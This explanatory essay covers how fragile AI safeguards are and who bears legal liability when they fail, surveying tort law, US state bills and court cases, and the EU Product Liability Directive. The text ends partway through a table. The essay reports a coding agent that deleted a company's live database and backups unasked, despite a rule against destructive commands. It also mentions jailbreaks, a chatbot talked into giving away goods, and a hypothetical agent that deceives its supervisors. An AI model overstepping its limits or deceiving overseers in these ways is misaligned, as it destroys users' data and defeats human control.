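# Do regulators and industry understand how fragile deployed AI systems are, and who pays when safeguards fail?

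## What AI safeguards are, how they fail, and who stands behind them

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI system from causing harm. Chatbots, coding assistants and similar products run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text and produce text or computer code in reply to a request. The companies that train these models teach them to refuse dangerous requests, screen their inputs and outputs, and watch for misuse. These measures usually work. A safeguard is fragile if it works under test conditions but tends to fail after small or ordinary changes in use, or under deliberate attack.

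The fragility of AI systems raises the questions of whether the companies that build and buy them, and the officials who regulate them, understand how easily safeguards fail, and who bears the loss when they do. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology*, researchers have known of such hazards for many years, while the public has heard little about them. The two questions are hard to separate, because a court deciding whether a company was careless looks at what the company knew or should have known, and a company that expects never to bear a loss has little reason to find out how likely the loss is.

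### Layers of protection

The innermost layer is training. Developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train models, adjust a model's behaviour with human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on the model and train it to handle them properly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, explains that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they are always responding to attacks that somebody has already found.

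Filters sit around the model and are typically separate programs, called classifiers, that score a request or a draft answer for danger and block anything above a set threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful material but also more harmless material. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content had gone unblocked because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. Monitoring covers accounts and whole conversations. When OpenAI detects a user who is planning to harm other people, it sends the conversation to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account and may alert the police if the threat is imminent.

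Access limits restrict what a system can do, whatever text it produces. They matter most for agents, which are AI systems that run code, use websites or take other actions with little step-by-step human direction. A business might let an agent read a database but not change it, cap the payments it can make, or require a person to approve any irreversible action. During testing, developers also run the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it from reaching outside systems.

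Training, filters and monitoring all work statistically. An engineer can calculate the load a bridge will bear from the strength of its steel and the shape of its structure, and a bridge that carries forty tonnes will also carry thirty. No comparable calculation or inference works for a language model. Its refusals emerge from billions of numerical settings rather than written rules, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. A model that refuses a request in one wording may answer it in another. If testers find that a model refuses 999 harmful requests out of 1,000, that result covers only the requests they tested, and an attacker will try others. Even if each new attempt had only an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of success, a person who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). Mature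 safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds but, as Bengio and colleagues put it, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

Access limits and sandboxes are better in this respect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as deterministic controls, which auditors can inspect and which do not depend on the model reasoning well under attack. An agent with no key to the payments system, for example, cannot make a payment. But somebody has to set the limits correctly, and tight limits reduce the work an agent can do, so businesses always have a reason to loosen them.

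No single layer is enough, so developers stack several, a practice known as defence in depth. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if layer *i* misses a share *m*ᵢ of attacks and the layers fail independently, the share that gets through all of them is *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand. If the same attacks get past all three, however, the stack still misses one in ten, no better than a single layer. Real systems probably fall between these two cases. Stacking layers also has a drawback, because some layers block harmless requests too, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found.

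### How safeguards fail

The most familiar failure is the jailbreak, in which someone deliberately gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse. Bengio and colleagues cite one crowd-sourced exercise that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. These attacks breached the companies' own usage policies and did not necessarily injure anyone, but the number suggests that successful attacks are not rare. People also don't need technical skill to make a system misbehave. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a vending-machine business that Anthropic's model Claude ran as an experiment. Anthropic employees talked Claude into steep discounts, and at the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices the system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

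Safeguards can also weaken in ordinary use, without an attack. OpenAI says that in very long conversations, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point a user who mentions suicide to a crisis line at first, but after many messages over a long period, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found a related pattern, with safe answers becoming less frequent as users persisted, and *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models drifted from their usual assistant character in therapy-like conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI reported improvements in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) but still called recognizing slowly emerging risk a "difficult, long-term challenge".

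An agent can exceed its instructions. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that the agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It was working in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system, when it hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by itself. According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, a rule against destructive commands was in place but did not stop the agent.

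The same incident also illustrates misconfiguration, where the people who set up a system give it more access than the task needs. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* traces the damage to an access token, a kind of digital key, that PocketOS intended for a limited function but carried broad permissions at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway's interface required no confirmation before deleting a storage volume, and the backups were on the same volume. Geo News reported that PocketOS got its data back two days later, but Techzine reported that several months of data could not be fully recovered.

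Each description suggests that a different party may be responsible. If the agent exceeded its instructions, responsibility may lie with the companies that built the model and the agent. If the token was too powerful, it may lie with PocketOS for using it, or with Railway for issuing tokens of that kind. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the whole industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds the protections to make that safe.

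### From developer to third party

A single failure can involve a long chain of parties, as it did at PocketOS. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor's maker turned it into an agent, Railway hosted the data, and PocketOS used the agent. PocketOS's customers were car-rental firms, whose own customers arrived to collect a car and found that the firm had no record of them. The table gives a general version of this chain. A deployer is a business or public body that builds a model into a service or uses it in its own work, and a third party is someone harmed by a system that they did not build, buy or use.

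| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, internal test results, conversations on its own apps | Training, built-in refusals, filters on its own service, the decision to release |
| Cloud host | Requests and answers on its servers, where its terms and the customer's settings allow | Abuse monitoring, how long it keeps records, a customer's access |
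| Deployer | Its own customers, data and business systems | Where the system appears, what it may say or touch, when a person takes over |
| User | Their own conversation | What they ask and whether they rely on the answer |
| Third party | Often nothing until the harm arrives | Almost nothing |

Many businesses rent a model through a cloud company instead of going to the developer. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, those developers have no access to customers' prompts, the models' answers or the service's logs. This protects customers' secrets, but it also means that the company that trained the safeguards does not directly see them fail there. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to two of its models on Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Under the terms in AWS's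 *Data retention*, however, AWS keeps the conversations for up to 30 days and may review them, and Anthropic does not receive them. Microsoft, in its guidance on abuse monitoring for the Azure OpenAI Service, allows eligible customers with highly sensitive data to apply for an arrangement without human review, and warns that detection of abuse may then be less accurate.

Deployers know their customers and control whether a chatbot sits behind a login, what subjects it invites and what account data it can reach. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* treats these choices as the context in which a court will judge whether a customer was right to trust the chatbot's answer. But deployers cannot see inside the model, so they depend on the assurances of a developer who cannot foresee every tool and task they will add. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands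 problem," in which responsibility, control and knowledge are divided among the participants and none of them understands the whole system. Makers of the outside tools that agents use may not fit any of the main categories in the European Union's AI Act.

### What people lose, and the law's vocabulary

The losses take several forms. The most serious is injury, including death and psychological harm. Others are financial. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812.02 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). There are also clean-up costs for investigation, repair and rebuilding records, which PocketOS's customers had to do partly by hand. People who rely on a system lose its service while it is down. Taxpayers fund the public enforcement that AI failures make necessary. The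 EU's AI Office alone reportedly employed 125 people in late 2025, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, who think it is probably understaffed. Common-law courts have generally been more willing to compensate bodily injury than purely financial loss, so a person left without a rental car may have suffered a real loss and still have no claim worth bringing.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. Negligence is legal responsibility for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, and a claimant normally has to prove both the failure and that it caused the loss. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says a court considering a business's chatbot is likely to ask whether the information was accurate, whether it was reasonable to rely on it, whether the business took reasonable care and whether loss resulted.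 Harder questions remain open, including how often a business should test its chatbot and who is responsible when an outside supplier provided the AI.

Strict liability makes people legally responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Courts have traditionally imposed it on people who keep wild animals or blast with explosives. Product liability law holds makers and sellers responsible for harm from defective products. In many places, claimants don't have to prove carelessness for at least some kinds of defect, though lawyers dispute how far these rules apply to software. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that carmakers must account for failures that arise from "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even abuse that a contract forbids. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not escape responsibility for failures caused by jailbreaks or very long conversations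 merely because its terms of service prohibit them.

In economics, an externality is a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction, as when a factory's smoke dirties a neighbour's washing. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI-generated sexual images of people who did not consent to them. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect. When the harm falls on outsiders, neither seller nor buyer has much financial reason to pay for a better safeguard.

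### Three views of who should answer

Defenders of existing law argue that negligence, product liability, contract and consumer protection law already cover AI failures, and that courts can extend them case by case. The Air Canada ruling is an obvious example for them, since the tribunal needed no new legal principle to reach it. But for this approach to work, claimants must be able to find out what went wrong and who knew of the risk, and in longer supply chains several companies hold that evidence.

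Others would make developers pay more of the cost, in some versions through strict liability. They argue that only developers can retrain a model, and that a company that pays for failures will spend more on preventing them. The strength of this argument depends largely on whether more spending can make safeguards sturdier, and on how many failures begin with a deployer's settings, which the developer never saw.

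The remaining view is that compensation comes too late for the worst harms, so governments or independent bodies should test models and stop unsafe ones before they reach the public. This approach needs tests that can find fragility in advance, but Bengio and colleagues report that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before release. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient to attack, which the University of Edinburgh article calls an "impossibly high bar" if read at face value.

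## The case for relying on existing law

Defenders of existing law can point to a long record of courts dealing with new technology case by case. In 1928 two tugboats lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed the storm warnings. No statute required tugs to carry receivers, and few owners supplied them, but a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable in 1932. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a chatbot company could not excuse a missing filter by showing that its competitors had none.

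A legislature that writes rules early has to guess which features of a technology will matter. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million. But developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power, so a later model could fall below both thresholds and be just as dangerous as the models the drafters had in mind. Negligence law has no fixed threshold; courts ask what a reasonable company would have done at the time, and the answer changes as tests and safeguards improve.

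But courts can also entrench mistakes. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early decisions about new expressive technologies sometimes become defaults for decades, so it asked for a prompt appeal in a chatbot case. The case-by-case approach therefore depends on someone appealing early errors so that higher courts can correct them.

Defenders also argue that useful systems should not carry unlimited liability. Millions of people use the same model, mostly without harm and often for little or no money. If developers had to pay for every injury, including those that no sensible precaution would have prevented, they might withdraw services that do far more good than harm. Negligence law limits their liability to failures that reasonable care would have avoided. Some scholars propose strict liability for AI developers. In Axios' *Making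 companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says courts are unlikely to impose it under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

Some lawyers who represent claimants also think much can be done under existing law. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer protection and product liability law are already available while Congress is deadlocked. State governments can use existing law too. More than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and California sued the company in November 2026.

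### How a court would judge a weak safeguard

If a developer's filter lets through a dangerous request and somebody gets hurt, the injured person would first have to show that the developer owed a duty of care. That may not be the hardest step, since a federal judge in Florida has accepted, at an early stage of a case, that releasing a chatbot to the public created a foreseeable risk that its makers could control.

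The claimant would then have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The filter's failure would not prove this by itself, since even a careful company's filter will miss some requests. The court would look at what the company knew, what its tests had found, what its competitors were doing, how quickly it responded to warnings and what a better safeguard would have cost. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that claimants will demand internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It also predicts that companies with thorough, documented testing will be in a much better position than those without.

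Causation may be harder to prove. In a civil case the claimant normally has to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the missing filter would have caught 60 per cent of requests like the one that led to the injury, the claimant can probably show this. If it would have caught only 40 per cent, the claimant may lose, even if leaving it out was plainly careless. Fragile safeguards are therefore a problem for negligence law, because the less reliable a safeguard is, the harder it is to prove that its absence made a difference in a particular case.

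Defenders of existing law can argue that courts don't always need to see inside an AI model to assign liability. Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, made this point to Axios. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that fact without studying the car's data. Courts have long made similar inferences when barrels fall out of warehouse windows. Lior thinks the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though the companies that host and deploy their models may deserve a share when their own choices contributed to the harm.

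Inferring carelessness from a failure works best where everybody agrees on what correct behaviour is. A competent driver stops at every red light, but no model refuses every harmful request, so one bad answer in a million conversations is weak evidence of carelessness. The evidence is stronger when an agent deletes a customer's live database without asking, or when a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to hundreds of people.

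Calo accepts that negligence is harder to prove while norms of reasonable AI safety are still emerging. But he thinks negligence law can push companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. If a company loses its customers' data, it can expect opposing lawyers to ask whether it had fixed known security holes and encrypted its records, which gives it a reason to do both beforehand. Over time, widely used precautions become the standard by which courts judge other companies.

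The comparison has limits. A security team can often close a known hole in a program completely, but a model retrained against one jailbreak may still be vulnerable to a slightly different version. Software makers have also used their licence terms to avoid much of the cost of insecure products. Calo's argument can still hold with imperfect safeguards, provided that some precautions clearly reduce harm and some companies would otherwise skip them.

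### The Hand formula

Judge Hand later gave a compact test for deciding which precautions a careful party must take. The case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while nobody was on board. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of taking precautions (*B*), the probability of an accident without them (*P*) and the size of the loss if it happened (*L*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

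*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a developer could improve its monitoring for $2 million a year. Without the improvement, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone will use its model to cause a $5 billion loss, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. Because the improvement costs less than that, the developer would be negligent not to make it, even though the disaster would probably not happen in any given decade.

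That calculation assumes the fix removes the whole risk. Few AI safeguards do, so the cost of the fix should be compared with the part of the expected loss it prevents. The table uses the same invented $2 million fix and $5 billion loss.

| Yearly chance of the loss without the fix | Share of the risk the fix removes | Expected loss avoided each year | Does the developer owe the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
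| 1 in 1,000 | All | $5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | Half | $2.5 million | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 per cent | $1.5 million | No |
| 1 in 5,000 | All | $1 million | No |

The answer changes at a probability of 1 in 2,500 if the fix removes all the risk. A court would therefore need to know whether the chance was nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, and nobody can currently measure the chance of a rare AI disaster that precisely. The burden also exceeds the engineering cost if the new monitoring blocks harmless requests or intrudes on users' privacy. In practice, courts rarely do the arithmetic, and American judges usually ask juries what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is more useful for showing what the parties will argue about.

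It also shows why liability can change a company's behaviour. Strangers would bear most of the $5 billion. If the developer itself would lose only $500 million, through lost customers and a damaged reputation, its expected loss would be $500,000 a year, and it would save money by skipping the fix. If it also faced a credible threat of paying the other $4.5 billion, the fix would be worth buying.

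### California's AB 316

A company might respond that none of its staff chose the harmful act and that the AI did it on its own. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe this as one of the main difficulties for existing law. Tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongs, recognises tools that people control and people who answer for themselves, but an AI agent fits neither description. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents, and the user and the developer can each say that they neither intended nor foresaw the copying.

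California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. The rule applies to a business that deploys a chatbot as well as to the chatbot's maker.

AB 316 is a narrow law that does not make anyone automatically liable. Claimants still have to prove their case, and defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that another party was at fault. If the PocketOS dispute came before a California court, the maker of the coding agent could not defend itself by saying that the agent deleted the database on its own. It could still argue that PocketOS had left an overly powerful access token where the agent could find it. Courts will also have to separate the banned argument, that the AI acted by itself, from the permitted argument that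 nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which may be difficult when the AI is an agent.

Mukherjee and Chang's own remedy also stays close to existing law. They would have courts treat how a system operates as evidence about the people behind it, and use its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. A developer that gave an agent broad powers and few checks would have trouble arguing that the result was an unavoidable accident.

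### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Before a court can weigh a safeguard's cost against its benefits, it has to decide whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and whether its answers are protected speech. Most US states allow strict liability claims over a product's defective design, while a user injured by a service will generally have to prove negligence. If the chatbot's answers are protected speech, the First Amendment may defeat either kind of claim.

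*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised all three possibilities. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones*, and that the app's design had contributed to his death. She also sued the company's founders and Google, where the founders had developed the underlying technology. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence and deceptive trade practices. In later testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia (2025) objected to a memory feature that she said "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

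The company asked the court to dismiss the case. It compared the claims to unsuccessful suits over songs, films and video games that had allegedly led to suicides (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*). It also argued that product liability law does not cover services or intangible ideas, and that Garcia had not identified a legal duty.

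Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on 21 May 2025. She accepted that courts do not usually treat words and ideas as products. Garcia could bring product claims over defects in the app's design, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not over the ideas the chatbot expressed. Conway also allowed claims that Google was liable as a component maker and had aided the wrongdoing. She reasoned in part that Google's employees had allegedly raised concerns about the technology years earlier, which could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

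The judge left the main speech question open. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", though she found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, the Free Speech Center reported. Garcia had argued that speech requires an intention to communicate and that a language model has no intentions in the human sense, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, agreed with Garcia. The digital-rights group EFF replied that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of its creators and users, and that without any protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

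EFF's concern about censorship is serious, but it doesn't settle whether an injured user can recover compensation. Newspapers have strong First Amendment rights and still pay for some false and damaging statements. A court could likewise protect chatbots from political censorship and still allow some claims over carelessly designed safeguards, though it is much less clear where it would draw the line.

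In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Eric Goldman argues that the judge's distinction between design and ideas fails because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app says. He considers it obvious that words strung together are speech. He also says an app can't be defective for lacking age checks if the First Amendment prevents the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened this point a month later by upholding a Texas law that requires age checks on pornography sites. His strongest objection may be to the ruling on Google. If supplying a component is enough for strict liability, a developer could be liable for whatever other companies build with its model, and might stop letting them use it.

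These questions never reached a higher court. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to immediately appeal a judge's refusal to dismiss a case. In July 2025, Conway denied permission for an early appeal. The parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms.

Other courts may still find the 2025 ruling persuasive, but it does not bind them. At that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. No court decided whether the app was defective, whether better safeguards would have saved Sewell's life, or whether Google knew what Garcia said it knew. OpenAI faces a dozen coordinated injury cases in California. According to the National Law Review, the company describes ChatGPT in its filings there as a "software based service",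 so the argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service will have to start again.

Settlements weaken the case for relying on the courts. A settlement may be best for a grieving family, which avoids years of litigation, and for a company that wants to keep its records private. But the public learns little about what went wrong, and other developers get no clear rule about what reasonable care requires. If the most serious cases keep settling, the standard that Calo hopes for will develop slowly.

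### Illinois and the offer of protection for disclosure

SB 3444 would have kept ordinary negligence law for most AI injuries but removed it for some of the worst. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced it in February 2026, and Cutinello, covering a Senate hearing for the *Daily Line*, described it as an initiative of OpenAI. The bill would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to come about through the model either helping someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

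To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety and security protocol, followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol had to summarise the developer's tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and monitoring plans, but the developer could remove trade secrets and security details. Developers could also meet the conditions by having a similar protocol and either accepting the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or giving a federal agency access to their models for testing. The whole law would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

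OpenAI gave two main reasons for supporting SB 3444. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). In testimony, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer warned against inconsistent state rules and called for a federal framework. Supporters of the bill could fairly add that lawsuits usually bring out a company's safety records only after somebody has been hurt, while SB 3444 would have encouraged companies to publish at least a summary beforehand.

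Critics thought the public would get too little in return for protecting developers from liability. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Lior said that lacking a guilty state of mind does not usually excuse companies from liability for highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, said developers would get near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

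The bill's text supports the critics. A developer could have been liable if its carelessness killed 99 people but protected if it killed 100. The bill also required a developer to follow its protocol before release but did not clearly require it to do so afterwards, when users find new jailbreaks and long conversations weaken safeguards. The $5 billion disaster in the Hand example meets the bill's size threshold. If it involved one of the listed weapons, a developer that had published its documents and followed its protocol could have skipped the $2 million fix and paid nothing, unless a court found that skipping it was reckless.

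In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that OpenAI did not support the bill's "liability safe harbor" (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and that some people had taken the company's silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records no committee vote on the bill, which went back to the Senate's assignments committee on 22 May.

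Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed and Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and pay for yearly independent audits. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the annual audit requirement was the first in the country. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

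The new law requires developers to disclose information but does not protect them from lawsuits in return. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer that skips an audit, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own safety framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's emergency management agency can separately charge $1,000 a day to a developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement or correct false information in it. Injured people cannot sue over a breach of the Act, but they keep every right they had under existing law. Those rights still matter for deterrence, because the most the attorney general can win for a first violation is half the cost of the hypothetical $2 million fix. But the Act exempts incident reports and unredacted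 audits from freedom of information requests, so an injured person who wants to see them will probably have to ask a court.

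## The case for making developers pay

The argument for making developers pay starts from their ability to fix a weak safeguard. A developer chooses how to train its model, sees the test results and can retrain it, while most people harmed by the model cannot inspect it. In the findings of its model bill on product liability, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, describes the developers of the most advanced models as having "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe.

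Developers can often fix the problem most cheaply too. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model that gives dangerous answers late in long conversations. The developer could retrain it for $2 million, or each business could buy its own filter for $5,000. The filters would cost $50 million in total and would probably work less well, so Calabresi's principle would place the loss on the developer. But if one business gives its agent a key to all its databases, that business can fix the mistake in minutes, and the developer may not know the key exists.

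Victims cannot factor the risk into a purchase either. A customer who knew that one chatbot gave dangerous advice ten times as often as another could demand a discount or go elsewhere. But few customers have such figures, and third parties have no say in which chatbot is used.

Negligence law leaves some of these victims with nothing even when it works as intended. In the Hand example, a developer would not be negligent if it skipped a fix that removed only 30 per cent of the risk. If the disaster then happened, strangers would bear the loss. Under strict liability the developer would pay, because the loss came from an activity it chose and profited from.

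Negligence or a defect is also hard to prove when a few companies hold the evidence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in a one-page case for a second model bill, calls this an "impossible burden", which is too strong because American courts can order companies to hand over internal records. But the process can take years, and someone with a modest loss will struggle to find a lawyer willing to start it. The institute's proposal would not help most people with modest losses, because it would apply strict liability only to the most powerful systems, and only when they cause catastrophic harm.

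### Weil's strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, the Touro University law professor who criticised SB 3444, has set out one of the most detailed versions of the case. In his research summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he identifies two gaps in American law. Claimants have to prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, usually as punishment for malicious or reckless conduct.

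Strict liability would close the first gap. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to blasting and keeping wild animals, two traditional cases for strict liability. American law calls an activity abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates large risks for other people even when done carefully. Training a frontier model fits the second condition quite well, because even a careful developer cannot guarantee that its safeguards will hold. The first is more debatable, because only a few companies train such models but huge numbers of people use them. The comparison is therefore much better for developing the most capable models than for running a shop's customer service chatbot. Ryan Calo doubts that courts would extend strict liability this way under current law, which suggests that legislators would have to do it.

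Weil makes a more unusual proposal about punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate. The developer would go bankrupt long before it had paid everyone, and in the worst cases nobody would be left to sue. He therefore wants courts to make developers pay for that risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that courts can handle.

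Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. The same flaw also has a 1-in-20 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $2 million. If *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *U* its cost and *q* the chance of the smaller accident, the punitive award *D* that would make the developer carry the whole expected loss is

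*D* = (*p* × *U*) ÷ *q*

This comes to $200 million, on top of $2 million in compensation for the victims of the smaller accident.

Like the Hand formula, this one depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10 million, the right award would be $20 million, and if it were 1 in 100,000, it would be $2 billion. American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said punitive awards should rarely exceed a single-digit multiple of compensation, and Weil's is 100 times compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a company for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's award would rest largely on harm that has not happened to anybody. A statute could give companies fair warning, but it might not survive a constitutional challenge.

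A developer could also work hard to prevent the small accidents that trigger these awards while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. In a discussion of this danger under the same post, one reply proposes giving heavy weight to how closely the risk of the small accident is correlated with the risk of catastrophe. A developer might then owe a large award if an agent deceived its supervisors to finish a task and injured someone in the process, because the same tendency could be disastrous in a more capable system. If an agent misread an invoice, the developer would owe little or nothing beyond compensation.

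Weil also wants developers to carry insurance. The required amount would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a February 2026 announcement of his talk (Harvard College, 2026). Without a requirement like this, a small developer could release a dangerous model knowing that it had few assets to lose.

Supporters of liability disagree about whether it should play the leading role in AI governance. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers create risks for other people.

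### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, puts part of this approach into law, mainly through national laws that member states pass. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules. A substantially modified product counts as new, even if the modification is a software update, so a model first released in 2025 could come under the new rules after a major update in 2027.

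The Directive makes software a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. European courts therefore won't have to repeat much of the American argument over whether a chatbot is a product or a service. Claimants have to show that the product was defective, rather than that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect.

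Several rules on defects apply to fragile safeguards. Courts must consider foreseeable use, including some foreseeable misuse, such as misuse by children. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. If a product exists to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm does, a court must take account of its failure to do so, and the same reasoning could cover a filter that a company sells as a safety product. But releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can retrain a model against a new jailbreak without admitting that the earlier model was unsafe.

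The European Union Directive does not make a developer liable for every bad answer. It sets no acceptable failure rate, so courts will have to decide how much safety the public can expect. A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every copy of a model version starts out identical, so a victim who proves a defect in one may make later claims much easier.

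The Directive compensates only natural persons, meaning human beings, and only for certain losses.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
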